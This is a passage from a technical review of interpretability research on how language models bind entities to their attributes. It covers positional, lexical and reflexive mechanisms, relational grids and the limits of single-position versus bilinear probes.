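With 20 groups, position determined the answer almost alone when it indicated a group at the start or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from groups near the indicated one, so the model seems to have had only an approximate position. Beyond position, the model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its group, and on the reflexive mechanism when it was the first, as one would expect from causal masking.

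The researchers found this pattern in nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on all ten tasks. Longer lists make longer texts, so they padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. Linear probes also read a group's place in the list less accurately as the number of groups grew, especially for groups in the middle of the list.

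The swap alone doesn't confirm the reflexive mechanism, because the model could also answer "pie" if the activation already contained the word. The researchers therefore replaced "pie" in the source passage with "cod", which did not appear in the original passage. At the layer they had been using, the swap did not make the model answer "cod", but one layer later it did. The earlier activation therefore held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the original passage, while the later one held the word itself. The later result also shows that the model wasn't refusing to name words missing from the passage.

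#### Where the model stores each kind of information

In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also swapped activations inside the passage, using sentences like "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q." They replaced the activations at the box letters, which come second in each object-box pair.

| Mechanism | What the activation at the box letter holds | Layers where the swap worked |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The pair's place in the list | 12–19 |
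| Lexical | The object in that box | 12–19 |
| Reflexive | A pointer back to the object | 6–12 |

They then blocked attention between selected positions to see how the information reaches the end of the prompt. Most of it passes through the word that the question asks about. When they stopped the last token from attending to that word and the token after it, accuracy fell from 98 to 8 percent.

To answer a reflexive question such as "What is in Box Q?", the model first has to copy the pointer from the "Q" in the passage to the "Q" in the question. Blocking that step in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 percent. A lexical question, such as which box the ball is in, already contains the name to search for, "ball". Accuracy on these questions stayed at 90 percent even when that word could not attend to any object or box in the passage.

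#### How well the combination fits

The researchers wrote the three mechanisms as one formula. For a swap that indicates group P by position, group L by name and group R by pointer, the score of the item in group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; P, σ(P)²) + w_lex[L] · 1{i = L} + w_ref[R] · 1{i = R}

The first term is a bell curve centred on P, with a width σ that depends on P. Each other term adds a bonus to only one group, because 1{i = L} is 1 when i is L and 0 otherwise. They ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R, averaged the model's answer probabilities for each combination, and fitted the weights on 70 percent of the combinations. The table shows how closely the predicted probabilities match the measured ones for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, where 1 is an exact match.

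| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as a single group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

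The paper's main comparison is between the full formula, which averages 0.95, and position as a single group, which scores 0.44. This makes the positional account look worse than it is, because a formula that puts all its probability on one group does badly whenever the real answers spread to neighbouring groups. Here it does slightly worse than a guess that gives every group equal probability. Position as a bell curve is a fairer comparison and reaches 0.69 to 0.84, though adding the other two mechanisms still clearly improves the score. The full formula also reached 0.92 to 0.95 for the same model on a sports task and for Qwen2.5 7B on both tasks.

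These scores describe the model's average behaviour when the three signals conflict, which they don't in an ordinary passage. In tests where position agreed with the pointer or the name, the model consistently gave the answer both signals indicated. A weak positional signal therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

When the researchers added up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, for about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. The positional signal nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

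### A second index for the relation

An order index for the person is not enough when a text states several facts about each one. Take a passage that contains "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" and later "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin". Austin and Berlin both belong to the second person, so a label that says only "second person" can't separate his birthplace from his home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that each attribute carries two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation:

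| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

The researchers generated passages of several sentences in five subject areas and recorded the activations at the attributes in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the directions in the activations that vary most closely with given labels, here the entity index and the relation index. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, with layer 15 at or near the peak. Two to five components were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the activations on the two leading components, the attributes formed a rough grid, with one index changing along each direction.

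#### Moving attributes across the grid

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved activations across it. They asked questions by example, in the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", because a question that repeated the passage's words, such as one ending "Jose is now living in", might let the model find the answer, Berlin, by matching text.

They chose 10,000 points on the plane and moved each attribute's activation h towards them:

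new h = h + α Wᵀ(p − Wh)

Here W projects the activation onto the plane, and p is the target point. Dai and colleagues measured the score the model gave the attribute after each move. Berlin, for example, scored highest in the region for the second person and second relation, and its score fell smoothly as its activation moved away. Each combination of indices had its own region, which they call a cell.

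They also shifted the indices in the question. Shifting the relation index of "Perm" in the example, or the entity index of "Jose", lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. In their explanation, the model takes the relation from the example and the entity from the question, combines them at the last token, and looks up the attribute in that cell.

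As a control, they disturbed the activations by increasing amounts, either within the grid subspace or in random directions. Accuracy fell substantially when they disturbed the grid subspace, but changed little or not at all when they used random directions, so disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The control is weaker evidence that the grid is special, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions will mostly miss whatever the model uses. The shifts to neighbouring cells are better evidence, since they changed the answer in a predicted direction.

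#### Is the grid only a record of position?

If every person's facts come in the same order, the relation index is just a count of the attributes since the person's name. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing the meaning of the relations. Their passages gave Bob four occupations, some that he holds and some that he dislikes, split two and two, one and three, or three and one. An index that only counted attributes would give the same pattern of similarities each time. In the grid subspace, the boundary between similar and dissimilar attributes moved with the meaning, and the shift was much less clear in a random projection.

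They also kept the first person's facts in their original order and either shuffled the facts about the second and third people or left some out. Each attribute kept the index of its relation, although its place in the sentence had changed. Projections fitted on either the original or the altered passages predicted the indices in the other set with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction. In 13 further patterns, where people had different sets of facts, the R² was about 0.95.

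These results are evidence against the labels recording only token order. The relation coordinate appears to record the relation's content as well, because two relations with similar meanings get similar values. "Index" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since a true count wouldn't depend on meaning.

It is less clear whether the model uses the same grid for every subject. A projection fitted on one subject area often predicted the indices poorly in another. Predictions improved when the researchers first added the average difference between the two areas, which they took as evidence of a shared structure. But they computed that difference separately for each cell, so the correction already contains information about the indices being predicted, which would improve the predictions somewhat even without a shared structure.

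### How the labels arise in training

Label edits also worked in the small networks studied in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, and worked best when the training data were varied. In an English version of the task, the input "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" has the answer "tall". The real inputs use arbitrary tokens in new pairings.

The researchers also looked for the label inside the trained transformer. They asked it the same question about the same two pairs in either order, so the right answer stayed the same but the pair containing it moved from first to second place. When they transferred the output of single attention heads between the two versions, two heads in the first layer pushed the model towards the wrong attribute. Those heads carried the pair's place in the order, and their outputs were similar whenever the place was the same, whatever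 the tokens. Heads in later layers then retrieved the attribute.

The edits worked just as well in the multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, so attention doesn't seem necessary for learning a label of this kind. The perceptron receives the whole input as one long vector and has no separate activation for each token, so the result doesn't show that it puts matching labels on an entity and its attribute. The edit changes a signal for whether the question is about the first or the second pair. Each pair also always occupies the same positions in these short inputs, so the experiment can't separate order of mention from token position.

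In a related task, networks could answer correctly before they had formed any label. They had to complete a short pattern of tokens in the same way as an example. With 100 tokens and two possible patterns, the edits worked in only 5 percent of cases when the networks reached 95 percent accuracy. With ten patterns, the edits worked in 95 percent of cases by that stage. With further training, the edits eventually began to work in the two-pattern networks too. More varied data therefore brought the label sooner, but the researchers leave open whether large language models go through the same stages.

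### Labels in models that read images

A label can link part of an image to a word. Vision-language models turn an image into tokens, one for each small patch, and pass these to a language model together with the text. *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* applies Feng and Steinhardt's label switch to one such model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. An image shows, for example, a green sphere and a red cube, and the text says that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The question asks what the sphere contains. Switching the labels on either the image patches or the items reduced accuracy from 1.00 to between 0.00 and 0.05. Switching both restored it to at least 0.95, and random vectors had no effect.

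Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, describe the labels for objects in an image as spatial indices that don't depend on what the objects are, and trace binding errors to failures in this system. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* reports where the spatial information comes from. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping activations at the last token transferred an object's position in a row at layers 20 to 22 and its colour from layer 23 onward. This order resembles the one Prakash and colleagues found for text.

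Most of the spatial information came from the vision encoder, which processes the image first, and the language model added a weaker signal. Linear probes trained on the patches that showed the objects could read each object's place in the row almost perfectly. The same probes also gave consistent predictions on the background, in strips aligned with the nearest object, so information about the objects' order isn't confined to the patches that show them.

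### Order, identity or a mixture

The experiments on text agree that a few directions in the middle layers carry much of the information linking an attribute to its entity, and that moving an activation along them changes the model's answer. Dai and colleagues' first study and the lookback experiments identify this information as order of mention. The grid adds a coordinate for the relation. *Mixing Mechanisms* argues that order is not enough, because its models also used the identity of the items. That study swapped whole activations, so it doesn't show whether the copied names and pointers also occupy only a few directions.

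Feng and Steinhardt's swaps don't rule out the lexical mechanism. In those swaps, the model used an "Italy" from a passage about Carol to answer a question about Alice. A copy of Carol's name on "Italy" could not have helped the model, but it need not have prevented the answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that when a swapped-in name or pointer matched nothing in the passage, the model relied on position alone. Position works best at the start and end of a list, and Feng and Steinhardt's passages had only two pairs, one at each end. Their results show that order can be enough in a short list, but the model may also store copied names, which a probe at one position might read.

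How the mixture works in ordinary prose is still uncertain. The text experiments used generated passages, mostly with a fixed or tightly controlled structure. Dai and colleagues say their study of the grid did not measure how much models also rely on other mechanisms. *Mixing Mechanisms* covers lists of 20 groups but not texts that return to the same person several times with new facts, where order, relation and identity could all help a model find the answer.

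## Can a probe at one token position read which attribute belongs to which entity?

A single-position probe reads the activation at one token position. If a model tracked who lives where only by labelling the order of people and countries, a short algebraic proof shows that such a probe could not tell whether Alice lives in France. But models also copy names and pointers between positions, so the proof covers an ideal case, and only experiments can show how close a real model comes to it.

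### The ideal case

Take a passage that places Alice and Bob in France and Thailand, one person in each country, and suppose that the activations follow Feng and Steinhardt's additive formula exactly. With only two pairs, a single number can stand for the label, +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. Let s be the label at "Alice" and t the label at "France":

activation at "Alice" = f(Alice) + s·u

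activation at "France" = g(France) + t·v

Here f and g are the content, and u and v are the directions along which the labels differ. Suppose also that whoever wrote the test passages tossed one coin to decide which person comes first and another to decide which country comes first. There are then four equally likely passages:

| Passage | s at "Alice" | t at "France" | Does Alice live in France? |
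|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France. | +1 | −1 | No |
| Bob lives in France. Alice lives in Thailand. | −1 | +1 | No |
| Bob lives in Thailand. Alice lives in France. | −1 | −1 | Yes |

Alice lives in France exactly when s and t are equal. The activation at "France" reveals t but not s. If t is +1, the passage is either the first or the third, and the answer is yes in one and no in the other. If t is −1, the answer is just as uncertain. Writing Y for the answer, H for uncertainty in bits and I for information in bits:

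I(Y; t) = H(Y) − H(Y given t) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(Y; s and t) = H(Y) − H(Y given s and t) = 1 − 0 = 1

So neither the activation at "France" nor the activation at "Alice" contains any information by itself about whether Alice lives in France, but the two together determine the answer. Even a deep neural network trained on a million passages would do no better than chance if it probed only one of them, because a probe's output can't contain more information about the answer than the activation it's computed from.

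Longer lists give the same result. With eight pairs in random order, the activation at "France" might show that France was the fifth country. But Alice is equally likely to be in any of the eight pairs, so the chance that she lives in France is one in eight regardless of France's position.

### Why adding up two activations also fails

Suppose we give a linear probe both activations. It multiplies each component by a weight and adds up the results, so the labels enter its score only as a sum:

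S(s, t) = c + αs + βt

The numbers α and β depend on the probe's weights, and c collects everything that doesn't depend on the labels. Adding the scores of the two matching cases, and then those of the two mismatched cases, gives the same total:

S(+1, +1) + S(−1, −1) = 2c

S(+1, −1) + S(−1, +1) = 2c

If the totals are equal, no threshold θ can separate the two groups. If both matches were above θ and both mismatches below it, the matches would add up to more than 2θ and the mismatches to less than 2θ, so the totals would differ. They would also differ if the matches were below θ and the mismatches above it.

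The argument also holds for probes that are nonlinear within each position. Two large neural networks could process the two activations separately, and the probe would still fail if it only added their outputs. Its score would be F(s) + G(t), and both totals would be F(+1) + F(−1) + G(+1) + G(−1). The probe lacks a step in which one activation affects how it treats the other.

An additive probe can still get three of the four cases right by answering "yes" only when both labels are +1. If the four cases are equally common, its accuracy is 75 percent, even though it cannot compare the labels. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe, would not normally produce this probe, because its training loss on such data is lowest when it ignores both labels and gives every passage a probability of one half.

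Multiplying the labels solves the problem, since s·t is +1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch. To do this with real activations, a probe needs a direction p that picks out the label at "Alice" and a direction q that picks out the label at "France". Writing x and y for the two activations, its score is

(p·x)(q·y) = xᵀ(pqᵀ)y.

This is a simple case of a bilinear probe, which scores two activations x and y as xᵀWy. An attention score has the same form, so a transformer can make this comparison even though an additive probe can't.

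### When a more expressive probe does help

The result changes if both labels are in one activation. Suppose attention has copied Alice's label to the position at "France", so that the activation there is

h = g(France) + s·u + t·v.

A linear probe on h still fails, for the reason just given. But a one-vector quadratic probe, which scores a single activation by hᵀWh, can recover s·t by multiplying the part of h along u by the part along v. A small neural network could learn the same product.

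The multiplication could also take place inside the model. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that a network could bind two items by storing their tensor product, which contains every component of one vector multiplied by every component of the other. With a vector a for each person and a vector c for each country, the first passage would be

M = a(Alice) c(France)ᵀ + a(Bob) c(Thailand)ᵀ.

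If the vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, then a(Alice)ᵀ M c(France) is 1 and a(Alice)ᵀ M c(Thailand) is 0. Both expressions are weighted sums of the entries of M, so even a linear probe can read the relation. But M takes up a lot of space, because the outer product of two vectors with 100 components each has 10,000 entries.

| What the model stores | Linear probe at one position | One-vector quadratic probe |
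|---|---|---|
| One label at each of two positions | Fails | Fails |
| Both labels in one activation, as separate components | Fails | Succeeds |
| The product itself in one activation | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If a linear probe at one position doesn't detect the relation between an attribute and its entity, it's reasonable to try a quadratic or deeper probe there. If that also fails, the relation may still exist as a match between two positions.

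### An index is not a name

Probes at the attribute often find information related to binding. Dai and colleagues decoded both an entity index and a relation index from the activations at attributes. In their example, a probe at "Berlin" could show that Berlin is the second person's current home. Identifying the second person as Jose requires the passage or another activation.

This distinction disappears if the dataset always mentions people in the same order. If Alice comes first in every passage, "first person" and "Alice" are interchangeable, and a probe at "France" can answer perfectly by reading only the label there. The probe would appear to have found that Alice lives in France, although it read only that France came first.

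A partial imbalance has a smaller effect. If Alice comes first with probability p and the order of the countries is still random, the label at "France" gives

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is zero. At p = 0.9 it is about 0.53 bits, and a probe that reads only the label is right 90 percent of the time. Reversing the two sentences would reveal the problem, but testing on more passages from the same source wouldn't, because they would have the same imbalance. After the reversal, a probe trained on passages where Alice always came first would be wrong every time.

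Bogdan and Lindsey trained a probe to predict, at every full stop, the trait of each character described so far. It has four linear classifiers and, for each place in the list of characters, a router that chooses between them. One classifier came to specialise in the current character and another in the previous one, and their weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). The probe can therefore predict from a single activation that the previous character is, for example, patient. But it identifies characters by their place in the list, so its success doesn't show that the activation encodes who that character is.

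### What real models store at the attribute

Causal masking guarantees part of the ideal case, because the activation at a token can't depend on later tokens. If a passage begins "Alice lives in France" and the dataset pairs names and countries at random, no probe at "Alice" can predict her country better than chance. A probe may succeed for someone mentioned later. If Bob's sentence comes before Alice's, the activation at "Alice" can carry information about his country, and if one of them lives in France and the other in Thailand, his country determines hers. When the countries are drawn from a large pool, ruling out Bob's barely helps a probe predict Alice's.

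That guarantee does not hold at "France", because the model may have copied Alice's identity there. Whether it does depends on the model and the task.

#### A task where both parts are at one position

Feng and Steinhardt found a clear exception to their labelling scheme in a multiple-choice task. The model had to classify a film review as positive or negative by giving the letter of the right option. They put the options before the review, so the model had to link letters to options before it read the review. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task in this format, so they used tulu-13b, which was trained to follow instructions.

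One prompt assigned C to "Negative" and A to "Positive", in that order, and another swapped the letters. The researchers copied activations from the end of each option line in the second prompt into the first. Copying only the activations at "ative", the last piece of the word, and at the whitespace after it reversed almost all of the answers.

These two tokens are the same in both prompts, and the options are in the same order. If the activations had contained only the option and an order label, replacing them would have changed nothing, so they must also have contained information about the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this "direct binding". They didn't train a probe on these activations, but the result implies that a probe could in principle read from them which letter belongs to which option, without using the letter's own position.

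#### Do later tokens copy the name they describe?

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more generally whether the words after a name store that name. They gave Qwen3-8B short prompts, such as a statement that Einstein is my friend followed by a question about my friend's name. They used 100 well-known names and five kinds of prompt. At the point where the model answers, they blocked attention to the name but left attention to all the other words in place. If those words had stored the name in a form the model could use, it should still have answered correctly. Almost all of its answers were wrong names or not names at all.

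When the researchers added a description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", the number of correct answers rose substantially, though most were still wrong. The description alone couldn't have identified the name, since it fits Newton equally well. When they gave each person somebody else's profession, there was no improvement, and adding "a human" had almost no effect.

The mismatched professions are the condition most like a binding task, in which the text pairs an entity with an attribute the model has no prior reason to expect. In that condition, the description didn't give the model a usable copy of the name. This supports the ideal case only indirectly, because each prompt had one person and the model had nobody to confuse them with. The test also measures what the model can retrieve, and a trained probe might find traces of the name that the model can't use.

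The other words still mattered, however. When He and colleagues stopped them from attending to the name, the model often failed to copy it exactly, even though the answer position could still attend to it. Restoring that attention in just two layers substantially improved exact copying in both kinds of prompt tested. The words after a name therefore seem to hold information that helps the model use the name, but not the name itself. This information could be, for example, an order label, but the experiment didn't identify it.

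#### Two pairs at one position

If models could routinely store complete pairs at one position, they should be able to handle sentences that require two pairs at the same position. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with prompts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here, "food" belongs both to what Alice prepares and to what Bob consumes. Qwen3-32B was barely above chance at completing a sentence about who did what, and several much larger open models often answered incorrectly.

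Most of the models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the food and can hold its own link to the food. The difficulty therefore seems to come from storing two links on one token. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded, which may mean that newer models can store more at a single position or avoid the limit in some other way. The test measured only answers, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

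### Reading states from a single mention

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which predates the work on labels, reports the best-known success of single-position probes on this kind of problem. The paper studies BART and T5, which have a separate encoder that reads the whole input before the model writes anything. Attention in these encoders runs in both directions, so the guarantee from causal masking doesn't apply, and the activation at an entity's first mention can include facts that come later.

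Their first dataset, Alchemy, describes beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The researchers trained a linear probe to read a beaker's final contents from the activations at its initial description. Here is how often it got everything about a beaker right, alongside their baselines:

| Method | Beakers entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0% |
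| Probe on T5 | 75.5% |
| Probe on a randomly initialised network | 64.9% |
| Assume the contents never changed | 62.7% |
| Give the most common final state | 32.4% |

The probe's score of 75 percent is only about ten points higher than that of a random network. But the probe does better than assuming that nothing changed, so the activations at the initial description appear to include some effects of the later instructions. When the researchers tried to read a beaker's contents from single tokens in the description of a different beaker, the probe was barely better than always guessing the most common state.

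To test whether the model also uses this information, the researchers took two inputs with the same initial beakers. The first input ended by emptying the first beaker, and the second ended by emptying the second beaker. The researchers then replaced the first input's activations at the second beaker's description with those from the second input. The share of continuations consistent with both beakers being empty rose from 38 to 75 percent for T5 and from 20 to 58 percent for BART.

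This is an exception to the ideal case, because the attribute is at the entity's own position. But the researchers choose that position, so the probe doesn't have to identify the beaker. The dataset also has an extreme form of the fixed-order problem. Every description starts with "the first beaker", then "the second beaker" and so on, so a beaker's name always matches its place in the list. The results therefore can't show whether the encoder tracks a beaker by name or by order.

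#### Relations from one side

The second dataset, TextWorld, consists of text-based games in which a player moves objects around. Li and colleagues used it to test relations between two objects, such as whether an old key is in a chest. They compared a probe that received the activations for only one object with one that received the average of the activations for both. The score is the share of game states for which the probe predicted every relation correctly.

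| What the probe receives | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| One object's activations | 41.4% | 55.5% |
| The average of both objects' activations | 49.6% | 54.4% |

The best randomly initialised network reached 21.9 percent. For T5, then, the second object added nothing.

The comparison can't establish that relations are stored at single positions or that pairwise probes are unnecessary, because averaging two activations is a form of addition. The probe also multiplied the average by a vector for the statement it was judging, such as "the old key is in the chest", but for any given statement the score is still the sum of a term for the key and a term for the chest. By the argument above, such a probe can't detect whether two labels match, so its success must come from something it can read without comparing the two activations. The experiment didn't include a probe that could compare them.

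It is also unclear where that information is stored. When the researchers tried to read an object's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object, the share of objects whose state was entirely correct fell only from 91.3 to 88.9 percent for BART and from 94.6 to 93.2 percent for T5. Either the encoder spreads information about each object over much of the text, or the games are regular enough for the probe to guess much of an object's state. All the games had the same room layout, though with different objects, and the test set came from only nine game worlds.

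*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) later raised a different doubt about Alchemy. It evaluated a language model's predictions instead of probing its activations, and reported results contrary to those of Li and colleagues. It also found that adding the true state of the beakers to the training data significantly improved a baseline model's predictions of that state, which suggests that the model did not already keep a full and usable record of the beakers.

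### The end of the question

A single-position probe is most likely to succeed at the last token of a question, because the model has to bring the answer to that position before writing it. *Legible Failures* tested this with a list of eight entities and their randomly assigned obligations, followed by a question about one of the entities. The researchers trained a linear probe at the question's last token in 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

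A high score could mean that the probe had detected only which obligations were in the list or which came last. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each of its eight entities in turn. A probe that read only the list would be right one time in eight (12.5 percent). The real probe's accuracy ranged from 11 to 98 percent and was above 12.5 percent in 15 of the 16 models, with an average margin of 37 points. In a separate replication with four entities, the researchers changed only the entity in the question. The probe then gave the new entity's obligation 73 to 87 percent of the time and the old entity's 10 to 13 percent.

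The probe sometimes found the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. In 14 of the models, it was right on an average of about 32 percent of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice from the list. The other two models made too few mistakes for a reliable estimate. When the researchers pushed the activation towards the probe's answer, accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by an average of 17 points. The probe was therefore reading something that could affect the model's output.

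None of this contradicts the algebra, because the last token comes after both the passage and a question that names the entity. By then the model can already have compared the labels and retrieved the result. A probe there reads the answer to only that question, so one would have to ask seven more questions to find out where the other seven entities' obligations were.

A probe's success also depends on the layer it reads. In Prakash and colleagues' stories about drinks, the last token held the drink's place in the order at earlier layers and the word itself only at later ones. A probe for the word could therefore fail at the earlier layers even when the model goes on to answer correctly. In *Legible Failures*, the layer that worked best was between 49 and 92 percent of the way through the model.

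The attention-blocking experiments in *Mixing Mechanisms* indicated that information about the pair also passes through the entity's name in the question. A probe at the "Alice" in the question might therefore succeed even when a probe at the first "Alice" fails.

### The most direct test

In the ideal case, if a model solves a binding task by position, a probe at the second member of a pair should be able to read the pair's place in the list but not the identity of the first member. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) ran essentially this test in *Seeing to Generalize*, while studying why training on images improves a model's performance on text.

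They trained a small 12-layer transformer on texts that list coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then assign an item to each shape. The question gives a colour and asks for the item, so the model has to link the colour to the shape and the shape to the item. Because the colour comes before the shape, causal masking allows the model to copy information about "red" to the token position of "circle".

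After training on text alone, the model answered perfectly for lists of up to eight shapes. Linear probes could read position in the list from the model's activations, but they couldn't read a shape's colour at the shape's token. Blocking attention between selected tokens gave results consistent with this. The question's colour word picked up a position from the matching colour in the list, and the shape in the later assignment picked up a position from the matching shape. At the answer token, the model looked for the item with the same position. No step that mattered passed a colour to a shape. All four training runs showed this pattern.

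The researchers then trained the same model on images of the shapes, and then on text again. The probes could now read the colour at the shape's token, because the model had begun to copy it there. The model was also more accurate on lists longer than those in training, scoring 69.5 percent compared with 37.2 percent for the model trained only on text. Depending on its training, one architecture can therefore solve the same text task with or without storing the relation where a single-position probe can read it.

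The result for the model trained only on text is the clearest evidence that a single-position probe can miss a relation that a model demonstrably uses. The probes were linear, though, so the result doesn't show that every probe at that position would fail. The inputs were also bare pairs of tokens, without the variety of ordinary prose.

Buzeta and colleagues found a weaker version of the same contrast in three generations of Qwen models. Probes at the shape token read the colour less well in the text-only models than in versions also trained on images. The researchers take this to confirm that the text-only models rely on position. But at the layer where their swap experiments had the most effect, they attributed 1.2 to 1.8 times as much of the effect to the items' identity as to position, even in the text-only models. The text-only models therefore probably do copy some identities forward,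 in which case a probe at a single position should be able to detect some of them.

None of these studies trained a non-linear probe on a large language model to name the entity from the attribute's activation, with both the pairings and the order randomised. The claim that no probe at "France" can name its resident, Alice, is therefore still an inference from the algebra and Feng and Steinhardt's swaps. The swaps show that labels are enough to determine the answer, but not that the activation contains nothing else.

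## Can a bilinear probe recover the bound facts?

A bilinear probe multiplies components of two activations, so unlike an additive probe it can detect whether their labels match. Researchers used pairwise probes to study grammar before anyone proposed such labels. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the words it depends on. Their structural probe learns a matrix B and estimates how many links separate two words in the tree from their activations x and y:

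‖B(x − y)‖² = xᵀAx + yᵀAy − 2xᵀAy, where A = BᵀB.

The last term has the form of a bilinear probe. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its parse tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, even though "store" is right next to "was" in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning found matrices that recovered parse-tree distances from ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, but not from their baselines.

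The estimated distance stays the same if we swap x and y. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that such a distance is designed to capture whether a relation exists, but not its type or direction. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), it is also unclear whether structural probes read abstract syntax or rely on simpler cues, such as how far apart two words are in the sentence.

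Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, used a more flexible design called edge probing. They pooled the activations within each of two phrases, joined the results into one vector, and trained a small neural network to say whether a relation held. The network's hidden layer lets one phrase affect how the probe treats the other, but the network might also work out the relation itself instead of reading it from the activations. When judging whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the probe on BERT-large had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 91.4 percent, compared with 75.7 percent for a probe on word vectors without context. On pronouns chosen to be ambiguous, the scores were only 61.4 and 53.0 percent, respectively.

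Ordinary sentences also contain clues that have nothing to do with binding. When Tenney and colleagues tested relations such as cause and effect, they found that a list of the words in the sentence accounted for more than 70 percent of ELMo's advantage over the context-free baseline. A word like "caused" is often enough to identify the relation. A test of whether a probe can recover bindings therefore has to pair entities and attributes at random.

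### Finding the words

Feng and colleagues paired people with attributes at random in the study that introduced propositional probes. Each passage describes two people and gives each a country, an occupation and a food they like. The goal is to recover all six facts from the activations as propositions such as LivesIn(Alice, France). Most experiments use Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. It has 40 layers, and each activation is a vector of 5,120 numbers.

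They generated 512 sets of facts from 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods, and put each set into a fixed template. GPT-3.5-turbo then rewrote each passage as a one-paragraph story and translated the story into Spanish. The probe works in three steps:

1. Four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods, read the activation at every token position in layer 20. Each gives the word it detects there, or nothing.
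2. For every country, occupation and food detected, the method computes a similarity score with every name detected.
3. It assigns the attribute to the name with the highest score.

The linear probes have one direction for each word, computed as the average activation for that word minus the average over all words of the same kind. A probe picks the word whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, unless all the dot products fall below a threshold. This is much easier than reading a relation, because the probe only has to recognise "France" at the position of "France".

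The directions come only from the template passages, so the stories and translations test whether the method works on new kinds of text. These kinds of text are not entirely new to the method, though, because Feng and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate validation samples of the stories and translations.

### Finding the labels

The similarity score should respond to the labels and ignore the words. Feng and colleagues could have trained a classifier on correct and incorrect pairs, but instead they derived the score from the way the model's answers depend on its activations:

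1. They take a passage such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore. Therefore, John lives in".
2. They erase the labels by moving the binding vectors of the two people to the midpoint between them, and doing the same for the two countries. The people now have the same label, so the model cannot use labels to tell them apart.
3. They add a vector x to the activation at a person and a vector y to the activation at that person's country.
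4. They measure F(x, y), the probability that the model gives the right country, averaged over both people and 20 passages.
5. They calculate how strongly each component of x interacts with each component of y.

The fifth step takes a mixed second derivative at the point where x and y are both zero:

H_ij = ∂²F / ∂x_i ∂y_j.

A standard approximation for small x and y shows why this is the right quantity to measure:

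F(x, y) ≈ F(0, 0) + (terms in x alone) + (terms in y alone) + xᵀHy.

Some changes might make a country a more likely answer regardless of who the question is about, and their effect would appear in the terms in y alone. H keeps only the effect of changing both activations together, which is what a match between labels should produce. H is a matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, so Feng and colleagues call this a Hessian-based method.

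H has about 26 million entries, and most of its directions should have little to do with binding. A singular value decomposition writes it as H = USVᵀ. The columns of U are directions for people, the columns of V are the corresponding directions for countries, and the numbers in S give the strength of each interaction. Feng and colleagues keep the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120 and score the activations at positions s and t by

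d(s, t) = h_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ h_t.

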